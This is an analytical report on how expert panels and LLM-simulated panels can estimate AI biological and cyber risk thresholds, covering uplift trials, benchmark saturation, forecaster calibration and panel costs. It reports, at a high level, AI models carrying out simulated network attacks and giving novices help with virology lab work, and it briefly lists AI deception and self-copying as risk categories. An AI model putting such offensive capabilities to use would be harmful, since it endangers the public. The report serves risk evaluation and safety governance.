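Estimates of biological risk can start from a measure closer to the harm than a puzzle. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that starts from the result of an imaginary uplift trial, for example that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti and Halstead then estimate how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to start an epidemic as a result. Group B's objection has less force here because the trial measures whether people can do the work, although there is still a large gap between synthesising a pathogen and starting an epidemic.

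The MIT Delphi study covered far more people and risks, but its categories are too broad to isolate either danger. One category combined biological weapons with cyberattacks. Another, for dangerous capabilities, included an AI system's ability to deceive people, copy itself and help design weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and that a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both. Even with every participant's answers, a reader couldn't work out the panel's estimate for a biological attack alone.

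### When a model solves the whole benchmark

A model that could solve all of Cybench was hypothetical when the pilot took place. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 35 Cybench tasks in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic had left out the other five tasks for technical reasons. It concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the most capable models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, a review from August 2026, lists four other cybersecurity benchmarks but not Cybench. Models are close to the maximum score on some of these too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 on CVE-Bench, though only 35 on the six-hour version of ExploitGym.

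SaferAI's curve would therefore put Mythos Preview and any better model at the same 40–65%, which hides real differences between them. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, several benchmarks made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look similar because both scored near the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. A new panel would need harder tasks, and would have to meet again once models had solved those.

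Outside testers have since found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It had to find weaknesses on different machines and exploit them in sequence. This supports Group A, since Group B had doubted that success on isolated puzzles would carry over to connected problems. But the simulated networks had no active defences, and the model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version was the first model to complete all the attack simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Group B's point about criminals' skill at using AI also matters less if a model can run most of an attack by itself.

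The experts assumed free access to the model, but Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners it had vetted, so 40–65% is not criminals' current chance of creating their malware. The pilot also assumed that the company's defences would stay the same, though defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

### Comparing the estimates with real attacks

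SaferAI did not validate its 2025 estimates against observed attacks because, according to Murray and colleagues, there was too little data on harm directly linked to AI. As a future check, they propose that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, its makers should review it.

That would catch a very large error but could miss smaller ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the true cost by 30%, the central figure would be $650 billion, well inside the existing interval. Researchers who repeated the same survey every year might still detect the rise, because many of the survey's errors would stay constant. But they would have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes ransomware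 income, such as police operations against the largest gangs.

The pilot's estimates are harder to check than the damage figures. To find out whether 25% or 58% of criminal groups succeed in creating their malware, someone would have to count the groups that tried and failed. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and companies can report only the attacks they detect. A controlled trial could count successes and failures, but its participants would be volunteers on a test network.

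## Testing experts' judgement about AI against known answers

AI has a short history of measurement, so organisers of an AI panel have few ready-made calibration questions. They need questions that come from the same field as the target question and require the same kind of reasoning. They must also be able to find out the answers soon, without the experts already knowing them.

Suppose a developer treats its biological threshold as crossed if enough beginners could do difficult laboratory work with its model's help. The target question is how many of 100 undergraduates with little laboratory experience would complete a set series of virology tasks in eight weeks with access to the new model. Test scores are the easiest facts about AI to collect, but someone who follows them closely enough to predict the next one to within a point may still have no idea whether a beginner can keep human cells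 alive in a dish.

### Where the answers could come from

The quickest source of known answers is the developer's own testing, which produces results before every release. Organisers could ask the panel to predict a dozen of these results before revealing them. The experts need to see the results anyway before they judge the target question. Staff who ran the tests could not take part in the predictions. An outsider should choose which results to withhold, because the developer could otherwise pick those that its favoured experts are likely to get right.

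The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, came close to this design. Baret, Révai and colleagues say it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people, including its own survey of adults' skills. The project sought consensus because the abilities of existing systems "should be knowable". If they are knowable, organisers could give a system the same questions and mark the experts' predictions against its answers. But they would first need to collect the experts' final views. In the later studies, experts answered a survey and then discussed it in a three-hour online meeting, where many explained how they would change their ratings. None of those invited to complete the survey again did so, so scores would have counted some answers the experts no longer believed. Baret and colleagues also warn that testing experts may alienate them.

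Uplift trials are slower and rarer, but they come closest to the target question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by the non-profit Active Site with 153 people, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. In the months between the experiment and its publication in February 2026, these results could have served as the known answers to calibration questions.

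The third source is forecasts that resolve within months. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, pointed out that many milestones in its questionnaire would come due within a decade and so provide evidence of how reliable each expert was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes regular tournaments on events six to 24 months away, partly to learn whose longer-term forecasts deserve more weight. Six months is too long to delay a release, but a standing panel could build up scores between releases.

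Such questions are easy to write badly. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), professional forecasters reviewed 149 program-written questions. They accepted about three-quarters and firmly rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Experts can also get help from AI forecasting programs, the best of which now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An expert who copied a program's answer would earn a good score without showing her own judgement, so organisers would have to forbid such programs or ask everyone to declare their use.

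### Five questions for a biological panel

A panel on the 100 undergraduates might receive these calibration questions, each to be answered with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile:

1. *What percentage of questions did the new model answer correctly on the virology troubleshooting test that the developer ran last week?* The test requires only written answers, while the target depends partly on what people can do with their hands. An expert could score well just by extending the trend from earlier models.
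2. *When specialists planned a laboratory protocol with the model's help, how many critical failures out of 18 did graders find on average?* People do the work this time, but they are specialists rather than beginners, and a plan on paper can still fail at the bench. The answer also depends on how long they had.
3. *In a finished but unpublished trial, how many of 77 beginners with access to language models completed all three core tasks?* This is nearly the target question, but about older models. An expert who thinks laboratory work defeats almost all beginners could get it right while knowing nothing about AI.
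4. *In the same trial, by how many percentage points did access to the models raise the success rate for growing cells?* This measures the models' help directly, but the wording has to say who counts. In Active Site's trial the difference was 13.5 points among everyone who started and 17.2 among those who attended regularly. It was also the task on which the models helped most clearly, so a panel that did well here might overrate their help elsewhere.
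5. *Between now and 31 March, how many new models will five named developers release with the safeguards meant for dangerous biological ability?* Anyone can check the answer, but it tests knowledge of companies more than of biology. A developer may add safeguards as a precaution without concluding that the model needs them.

The answer to the fifth question also depends heavily on the question's exact wording. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so an expert who had predicted it almost to the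 week would have received no credit.

### The laboratory trial as a test of experts

Active Site's trial did in fact score a panel. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its results before they were known. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. These were their median predictions of the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks:

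| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three overestimated the number of successes, especially with the models. Luck could explain some of the error for the internet-only group, since five or fewer successes would occur about 9% of the time if the true rate were 12%. It can hardly explain the error with the models, since four or fewer successes out of 77 would occur only about 0.4% of the time even if the true rate were the superforecasters' 16%.

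The ranking changes if the experts are scored on uplift, meaning how much the models help. The virologists' medians imply that access to the models would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Success was too rare for the trial to measure this factor well, and its 95% interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, includes both predictions. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists, whose predictions of the success rates were the least accurate, may therefore have been the most accurate on uplift. A developer whose threshold concerns uplift should score its panel on uplift, and needs a trial in which enough people succeed to measure it.

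Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards accurate, narrow ranges. The 15 best scorers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to background, the chance of having no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. Weighting judgements by these scores would have given very little weight to the virologists, who knew most about viruses. That might be right, but all 12 questions came from one experiment, so someone who overestimated how well beginners cope in a laboratory would probably have missed several of them for the same reason.

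The trial's participants also disagreed about how useful the models were. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access became less convinced that the models had helped them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. An expert who has watched beginners struggle with a model may therefore judge the target question differently from one who has only read its test scores. The models did help people get started, since a larger share of the group with access reached the intermediate step in 21 of 22 cases. The completion rate alone therefore understates the models' effect.

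### Forecasts of test scores

When experts predict scores on written tests, they usually make the opposite mistake and expect too little of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters on risks to humanity, along with shorter-term questions that could be checked. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened on four measures of AI progress:

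| Measure | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four, although they later beat the virologists on the laboratory trial. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the AI experts' calibration had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

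The institute's more recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 it asked its standing panel to predict the best score AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The miss looks larger in percentages than in problems solved. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which the previous best models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two.

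The panel's next forecast of this kind, in spring 2026, concerned the longest software task that a model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, nearly eight months before the year's end. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who answered in the last three days could have looked up that figure. To use such a question for calibration, organisers would have to record when each expert answered and disregard answers given after the figure was available.

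Experts also underestimated AI progress in the institute's first study of biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 forecasters how the danger would change if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the specialists did not expect a model to match that team before 2030. OpenAI's o3 appears to have done so by spring 2025, when it outscored 94% of expert virologists on the test.

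Forecasts about AI are not always too low. The blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025, including four about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework. Its predictions were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. This is one person's record over one year, but it is a reason not to correct every expert's forecast upwards.

These errors are a problem if a panel's calibration questions are all about test scores. If AI improves faster than expected, an expert will tend to guess too low on all of them, so ten questions may provide little more evidence than one. Cooke's score treats the questions as independent, so it would overstate the evidence that she is poorly calibrated. She might also learn to raise all her estimates, which would have made her predictions of the laboratory trial worse. A mixture of questions about tests, trials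 with people and real-world use would show whether she can tell when higher estimates are warranted.

Organisers should also compare experts with a simple rule. On the 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved, which covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI, the typical forecaster failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This is partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But a panel that can't beat the trend rule on the calibration questions has shown no special insight into AI.

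### Programmers and their own speed

People who use AI every day can also be wrong about what it does for them. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work on real tasks from their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). Outside experts METR consulted also expected AI to save time.

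METR doubted Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 because of that finding, but the finding concerns early 2025. METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools. Among ten programmers from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among 47 new recruits, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these later figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others.

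A programmer who predicted a 20% saving would have been badly wrong on the first study and close to the estimate for the returning programmers on the second. Her score should therefore include the date and the tools she used, since it is weak evidence of how well she would judge later tools. The second study's answer is also too uncertain to separate good experts from mediocre ones, because predictions of a 30% saving and of no saving both fall inside the interval for the returning programmers.

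### The objection to probabilities of catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by citing how often similar events have happened, by deriving it from a well-tested theory, or by pointing to her record on similar forecasts. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar events to count, no theory that yields a number, and no record of comparable forecasts. They also argued that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that putting a figure on such a belief makes it look better supported than it is.

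Expert estimates of AI risk are now common. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's answer was 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. A careful survey can show that experts hold these opinions, but not that 10% is a better answer than 1%.

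Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when the event is less extreme. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a large man-made epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The first estimate implies an 86% chance of fifty years without one, and the second implies 47%. Fifty years without an epidemic would therefore favour the first expert by less than two to one. Cooke and Goossens would have to concede much of this objection, since their own method depends on related measurements.

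Capability thresholds mostly require judgements that can be tested, such as what a beginner can do in a laboratory with a particular model. Active Site has already watched 77 people try this. A panel can predict the result of such a trial and receive a score within months. If a safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives beginners a certain amount of help, the panel only has to judge how much help the model gives, not estimate the chance of an epidemic.

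The reply only partly answers the objection. Somebody had to decide that this amount of help was dangerous enough to justify safeguards, and that decision rests partly on a belief about how often beginners with laboratory skills would cause a disaster. No trial can test that belief, but a developer could publish it separately so that readers know which part of the argument has been tested.

### From laboratory skill to epidemics

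If people who predict trials and test scores well also judged catastrophes well, organisers could give their opinions on catastrophe more weight. The broadest evidence on this comes from the 2022 tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero. Nobody knows which long-run estimates are right, so skill may still carry over. But accurate forecasters tended towards neither high nor low estimates, so identifying them doesn't settle the dispute about how large the risks are.

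The laboratory trial is a narrower test because its subject is much closer to the catastrophe in question. Parry and colleagues asked all 77 forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. The median among the 15 who had best predicted the trial's results was 0.18%, but the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference. Selecting the forecasters with the best scores therefore left most of the disagreement in place.

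Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so some may have been following the group.

Organisers can also ask experts in advance how a result would change their minds. If a new trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with the models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7%. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used the same approach for automated research. Experts said they would learn little from a model beating people at day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. If a model beat people at open-ended projects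 lasting a month, their median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI development would rise to about 20%. Organisers can use these answers to choose calibration questions, because a result that would change nobody's mind about the danger is probably a poor test of who understands it.

However, experts may not react to a result as they said they would. In the institute's first study of biological risk, the median specialist put the yearly chance of a large man-made epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching the top virologists. By the time Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel, o3 had apparently matched them, yet the median estimate was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions, and the 1.5% assumed several abilities rather than one. Even so, a developer that had planned its safeguards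 around the rise to 1.5% would not have seen any rise in the next panel's estimate.

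## Cost, time and the interval between model releases

Completing one of SaferAI's cyber risk models took up to a month of part-time work from each expert, according to Murray and colleagues. Anthropic announced at least six new models between September 2025 and July 2026, or about one every two months. A panel working at SaferAI's pace could take up to half of that time, and it couldn't judge a model's test results before the model was ready to test.

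### What past studies took

The number of questions probably explains most of that month. An expert on the ransomware model who answered all 50 questions in both rounds, with four numbers for each, supplied 400 numbers as well as written reasons. SaferAI spread the work out partly to prevent fatigue and partly because it is hard to gather so many specialists at once. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months.

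If a month of part-time work means 40 hours, the nine experts worked 360 hours in total. *Scalable Delphi* puts experts' fees at up to several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, the panel would cost $108,000, excluding the organisers' pay.

SaferAI's pilot was far cheaper because it covered only one step of an attack. Its workshop took 16 hours of experts' time, allowing for the two people who left early, or $4,800 at the same rate. A capability judgement is more like the pilot than the full risk model, since the developer mainly needs to know whether one ability has reached a stated level.

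Interviews for the classical model also take little time, at most 32 hours in total for the panel of eight that Cooke and Goossens recommend. Preparing the questions takes longer, and organisers who ask calibration questions about the near future must wait to learn the correct answers.

Delphi studies are slower because every round involves waiting for busy people to reply. In a 2009 guide cited in *Scalable Delphi*, Theodore Gordon estimates that a three-round study takes three to four months, and MIT's three rounds ran from September to November. Soares and colleagues describe a shorter version from the European Food Safety Authority, in which the organisers fix the number of rounds beforehand and then average the answers instead of waiting for the experts to agree. One study of advanced melanoma used this version with three specialists and two rounds.

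Soares and colleagues also describe a protocol from the Medical Research Council in which experts answer separately and an analyst averages their distributions with equal weights. It's probably the quickest protocol that still produces a proper record, and researchers have run it remotely through a web application. But the experts don't discuss the question, so if one of them misreads it, the error can enter the average uncorrected.

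IDEA falls between these. Hemming and colleagues ran the Great Barrier Reef exercise remotely in five weeks, with 21 questions, including those for a separate study of weighting. They warn that structured protocols can be expensive, particularly when organisers bring experts to one place.

The effort a SSHAC study takes depends on its level. Someone who already knew a model's test results could probably finish a Level 1 review in days, while a Level 4 panel needs several workshops. Such a project could become very large. NUREG-1150, the reactor study that came before SSHAC, used several hundred experts over multiple years, according to *Scalable Delphi*.

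| | Experts' time | Calendar time | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short IDEA workshop, as in SaferAI's pilot | 16 hours in total | One afternoon, after preparation | Before a release |
| Classical model, with questions ready | Up to 32 hours for eight experts | Probably one or two weeks | Before a release |
| SSHAC Level 1 or 2 | One analyst, plus calls to specialists at Level 2 | Probably days to weeks | Before a release |
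| IDEA by email, as on the Reef | Two rounds of 21 questions | Five weeks | Between releases |
| SaferAI's full risk model | Up to a month, part-time, from each expert | Weeks or months | Between releases, if it keeps to a month or so |
| Three-round Delphi | Depends on the questionnaire | Three to four months | Neither |
| SSHAC Level 4 | Several workshops and two sets of answers | Probably a year or more | Neither |

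A study that fits neither slot can still help with questions that outlast any one model, such as which dangers the thresholds should cover.

### Eighty-one days

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report shows how long outside scrutiny can take. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, and METR began its review 29 days later, on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then shared two final versions on 27 April, 52 days after the review began.

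Anthropic had already answered more than two dozen of METR's questions for an earlier review, which gave METR a head start. Still, by the time METR finished, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's conclusions explicitly did not apply to that model.

A panel answering a prepared question would have less to do than METR, whose reviewers had to work out what Anthropic's argument was, ask for the evidence behind it and negotiate over the wording of the report. Anthropic also checked the review for sensitive information before publication but removed nothing. Some of this work would be unnecessary if the developer handed over a complete file on the first day. Even so, a review of this depth seems unlikely to finish before a release unless it begins well before the model is ready.

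### Keeping a scored panel

A developer could save several weeks by recruiting its experts before it needs them. SaferAI approached 43 specialists to find nine, and a developer that begins recruiting when its model is nearly finished has started too late. A standing panel, like the one on Montserrat, would already have signed confidentiality agreements, practised giving percentiles and built up scores on calibration questions.

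Those scores needn't come from separate exercises. Soares and colleagues describe a study by Colson and others in which experts predicted how often bacteria would resist particular antibiotics. The ten calibration questions were about the same resistance rates in earlier periods. An AI panel could estimate how many graduates had succeeded with the previous model before estimating how many would succeed with the new one. Organisers would have to keep the earlier result secret until the panel had answered, which may be awkward if the developer has published it.

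If each member of a ten-person panel spent ten hours on each of six releases a year, the fees would cost $180,000 at $300 an hour. A frontier developer could probably afford this, but it might struggle to keep specialists on the panel, since six confidential assignments a year at short notice would suit few people with other jobs. A panel of 15 could take turns, though each member would then build up a score more slowly.

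A standing panel also becomes less independent over time. Members who depend on the developer's fees may hesitate to delay its products, and people who have worked together for two years may start to make the same mistakes. An outside body could pay the members and replace a few each year, but the panel would lose the accumulated scores of those who leave.

### Answering before the test

Experts can also do most of their thinking before the model exists. SaferAI's curve, which gives an estimate for any Cybench result, shows how.

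The developer in the running example might ask its security panel how many of the 100 graduates would succeed with models that solved different shares of an unpublished set of hacking tasks. These are invented answers:

| Share of tasks the model solves | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median number of successful graduates | 3 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 35 |

If the new model solves 70% of the tasks, the estimate is halfway between 9 and 18, or 13.5 graduates. A developer that treats the threshold as crossed at 20 graduates can also calculate the score at which this happens:

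80 + 20 × (20 − 18)/(35 − 18) ≈ 82%.

Once the test results arrive, the lookup takes minutes. However, the experts must judge a hypothetical model from a single number, so they can't account for surprising behaviour in the real one, such as an ability to run dozens of attempts at once. Using several tests would give them more information but require many more questions, since three tests with five levels each produce 125 combinations.

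The lookup also assumes that models master tasks in order of difficulty, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. Two models that each solve 70% of the tasks could have solved different ones, and only one might be able to get past the first machine on the test network. The organisers should therefore send the panel the detailed results and ask whether anything in them makes the advance estimates unsafe to use.

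SaferAI also reduced the work by not asking about steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Raising such a probability to 100% would multiply the final risk by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Leaving out one such step is reasonable, but leaving out four could miss a near doubling of the final risk.

### Meeting only when the result is close

With advance estimates, the developer could convene a full panel only when the answer is uncertain. It might do so if the lookup gives between 10 and 30 graduates, which corresponds to scores from about 62% to 94%. It would release the model with its usual safeguards if the result fell below that range, and apply the stronger ones if it fell above.

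The range has to be wide enough to allow for error in the test score. Near the threshold, a difference of five percentage points in the score changes the estimate by up to four graduates. If repeated runs of the test vary that much, looking up the estimate for the same model could give 17 graduates one day and 21 another.

A systematic error is worse. Suppose the model could solve 75% of the tasks with good tools, but the developer tests it carelessly and records 60%. The lookup gives 9 graduates instead of about 16, so the panel never meets and nobody examines the developer's testing. An outsider could reduce this danger by choosing some apparently safe releases at random for a full panel.

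The saving also shrinks as models improve. Anthropic was unsure about both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a rule like this would probably have required a panel for both. A developer that can't wait for the panel could initially treat the threshold as crossed, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, and relax its safeguards if the panel finds otherwise.

### Ten working days

Together, these measures could let a full panel finish within two working weeks. The following schedule is an untested illustration that assumes a standing panel of ten, an outside organiser, and a question and pooling rule that everyone agreed on before the model was ready.

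| Day | Work | Hours per expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer names the exact version of the model. The organiser sends out the question, the rule and the evidence, apart from a dozen test results | 1 |
| 2 | Experts predict the missing results, which an outsider has chosen, and the organiser then reveals them | 1 |
| 3–4 | Experts use the model and study the evidence | 4 |
| 5 | Experts send their first private estimates, with reasons | 1 |
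| 6 | The organiser plots the answers and looks for signs that someone has misread the question | 0 |
| 7 | Experts discuss their differences with a facilitator | 2 |
| 8 | Experts send their final private estimates and explain any change | 1 |
| 9 | One analyst calculates the result and another repeats the calculation from the raw answers | 0 |
| 10 | The developer receives the result and records its decision | 0 |

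Each expert gives ten hours, so the panel costs $30,000 in fees at the earlier rate, plus the organisers' time. The developer would also have to keep the model unchanged for two weeks. If it retrains the model on day 6, the experts will have judged a version it won't release.

The schedule rules out new evidence that takes long to collect. Active Site's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, so the panel could use earlier trials but could not commission one on the new model. Four hours with a model is also very little time. METR was already sceptical when employees who hadn't used a model much judged its upper limits, and outside experts would know the model even less well.

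The schedule has no spare time for mistakes in the question either. If the experts discover on day 7 that half of them pictured the wrong test network, they can correct their estimates the next day, but nobody has time to collect evidence about the right network. The organisers should decide beforehand what to do in that case. The safest rule is to record that the panel reached no result and keep the stronger safeguards until it does. The schedule also leaves no time for a review like METR's, which would have to follow the release.

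### Simulated panels

Language models could answer the panel's questions in minutes. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, test this idea in *Scalable Delphi*. Their simulated panel works as follows:

1. The organisers write a description of each expert, called a persona. One is a defensive security specialist with ten years' experience, and another reverse-engineers malware.
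2. A language model receives the question, the evidence and one persona, and produces an estimate with a range and a written reason. It does this separately for each of five personas.
3. Another run of a language model acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments without naming the personas.
4. Each persona receives the summary and gives a revised estimate.
5. A program combines the final estimates, usually by taking their mean or median.

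Lorenz and Fritz used this method to repeat SaferAI's ransomware study. The exercise took 10.7 minutes and cost $10.94 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It took about as long with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 but cost $75.59. At those prices, organisers could run a panel for every model release, repeat it whenever new evidence arrived, and remove one piece of evidence at a time to see which pieces mattered.

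SaferAI's own version also uses five personas. Before giving an estimate, the language model has to work out what a system able to solve the benchmark task could do, and then check its first answer for overconfidence. SaferAI dropped the second round because it made little difference to the quality of the estimates in early experiments.

### Hidden scores

To test the accuracy of simulated experts, Lorenz and Fritz took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results for 10 to 23 AI systems each, hid one result at a time, and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the others. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the remaining scores was off by 12 to 20 points.

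The models had not just memorised the answers. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the Cybench scores without giving them any evidence, the errors were 13 to 19 points. The estimates were also almost as good for systems whose results came out after the models' training data ended.

A further test checked whether the estimates depended on the evidence. With the names of the systems and benchmarks removed, the correlation between estimates and true scores was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on the CyberGym benchmark. The correlation can be negative because hiding a high score lowers the average of those that remain. With all the information restored, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92, and most of the improvement came from the systems' names.

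These are good results, but they come from predicting test scores from other test scores, and that skill may not extend to judging what a beginner will achieve. Lorenz and Fritz accept that this is only partial validation, because nobody can observe the quantities they ultimately want. The hidden-score tests also used a single round, so they don't show whether the mediator's summary and the second round improve accuracy.

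The largest error on CyberGym occurred when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel could see, so the panel had to extrapolate. This error is the most relevant to a new release, because a developer with a record-breaking model would need the same kind of estimate. The ranges offer little protection against such errors, since they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

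### Comparisons with people

Murray and colleagues compared the estimates of SaferAI's simulated experts with those of the nine people who had estimated values for the ransomware model. For probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker gets into a network, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

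Those differences grow when the program multiplies the factors together. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage from each success were all 70% too low, the total would be about 3% of the true figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). That is an extreme case, but the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the simulated results may be systematically too low.

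Eight attack scenarios relied on simulated experts, whose estimates in two of them implied that the AI systems of the time would reduce the damage. Their reasons included that AI tools would mislead and hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the starting figures, and so excluded the rare, very large losses that had raised the average. Sometimes they expected less help from a model that could solve harder tasks, although they were told in the question that it could also solve all the easier ones.

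It would be tempting to correct for this by raising every simulated estimate of a quantity, but the direction of the error depends on the language model. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study, they got these medians for the number of attackers with access to the most capable AI:

| | Number of attackers |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 |

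Both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as police action and a crowded market, so their written reasons don't explain the gap. The human figure may also be wrong, but a developer's choice between the two models would in effect determine the result.

The two human groups in SaferAI's pilot were 16.6 percentage points apart, and GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the more worried group on average. In SaferAI's earlier experiments, its simulated experts were closer to people who gave lower estimates. A simulated panel can therefore agree closely with human experts without helping anyone decide which experts to believe.

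Outside cybersecurity, Lorenz and Fritz used simulated panels to repeat an expert study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050, under strong warming, the simulated panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120 millimetres. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's report on the nine scenarios, so the two main tests of simulated panels on AI risk are not fully independent.

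### Five personas, one mistake

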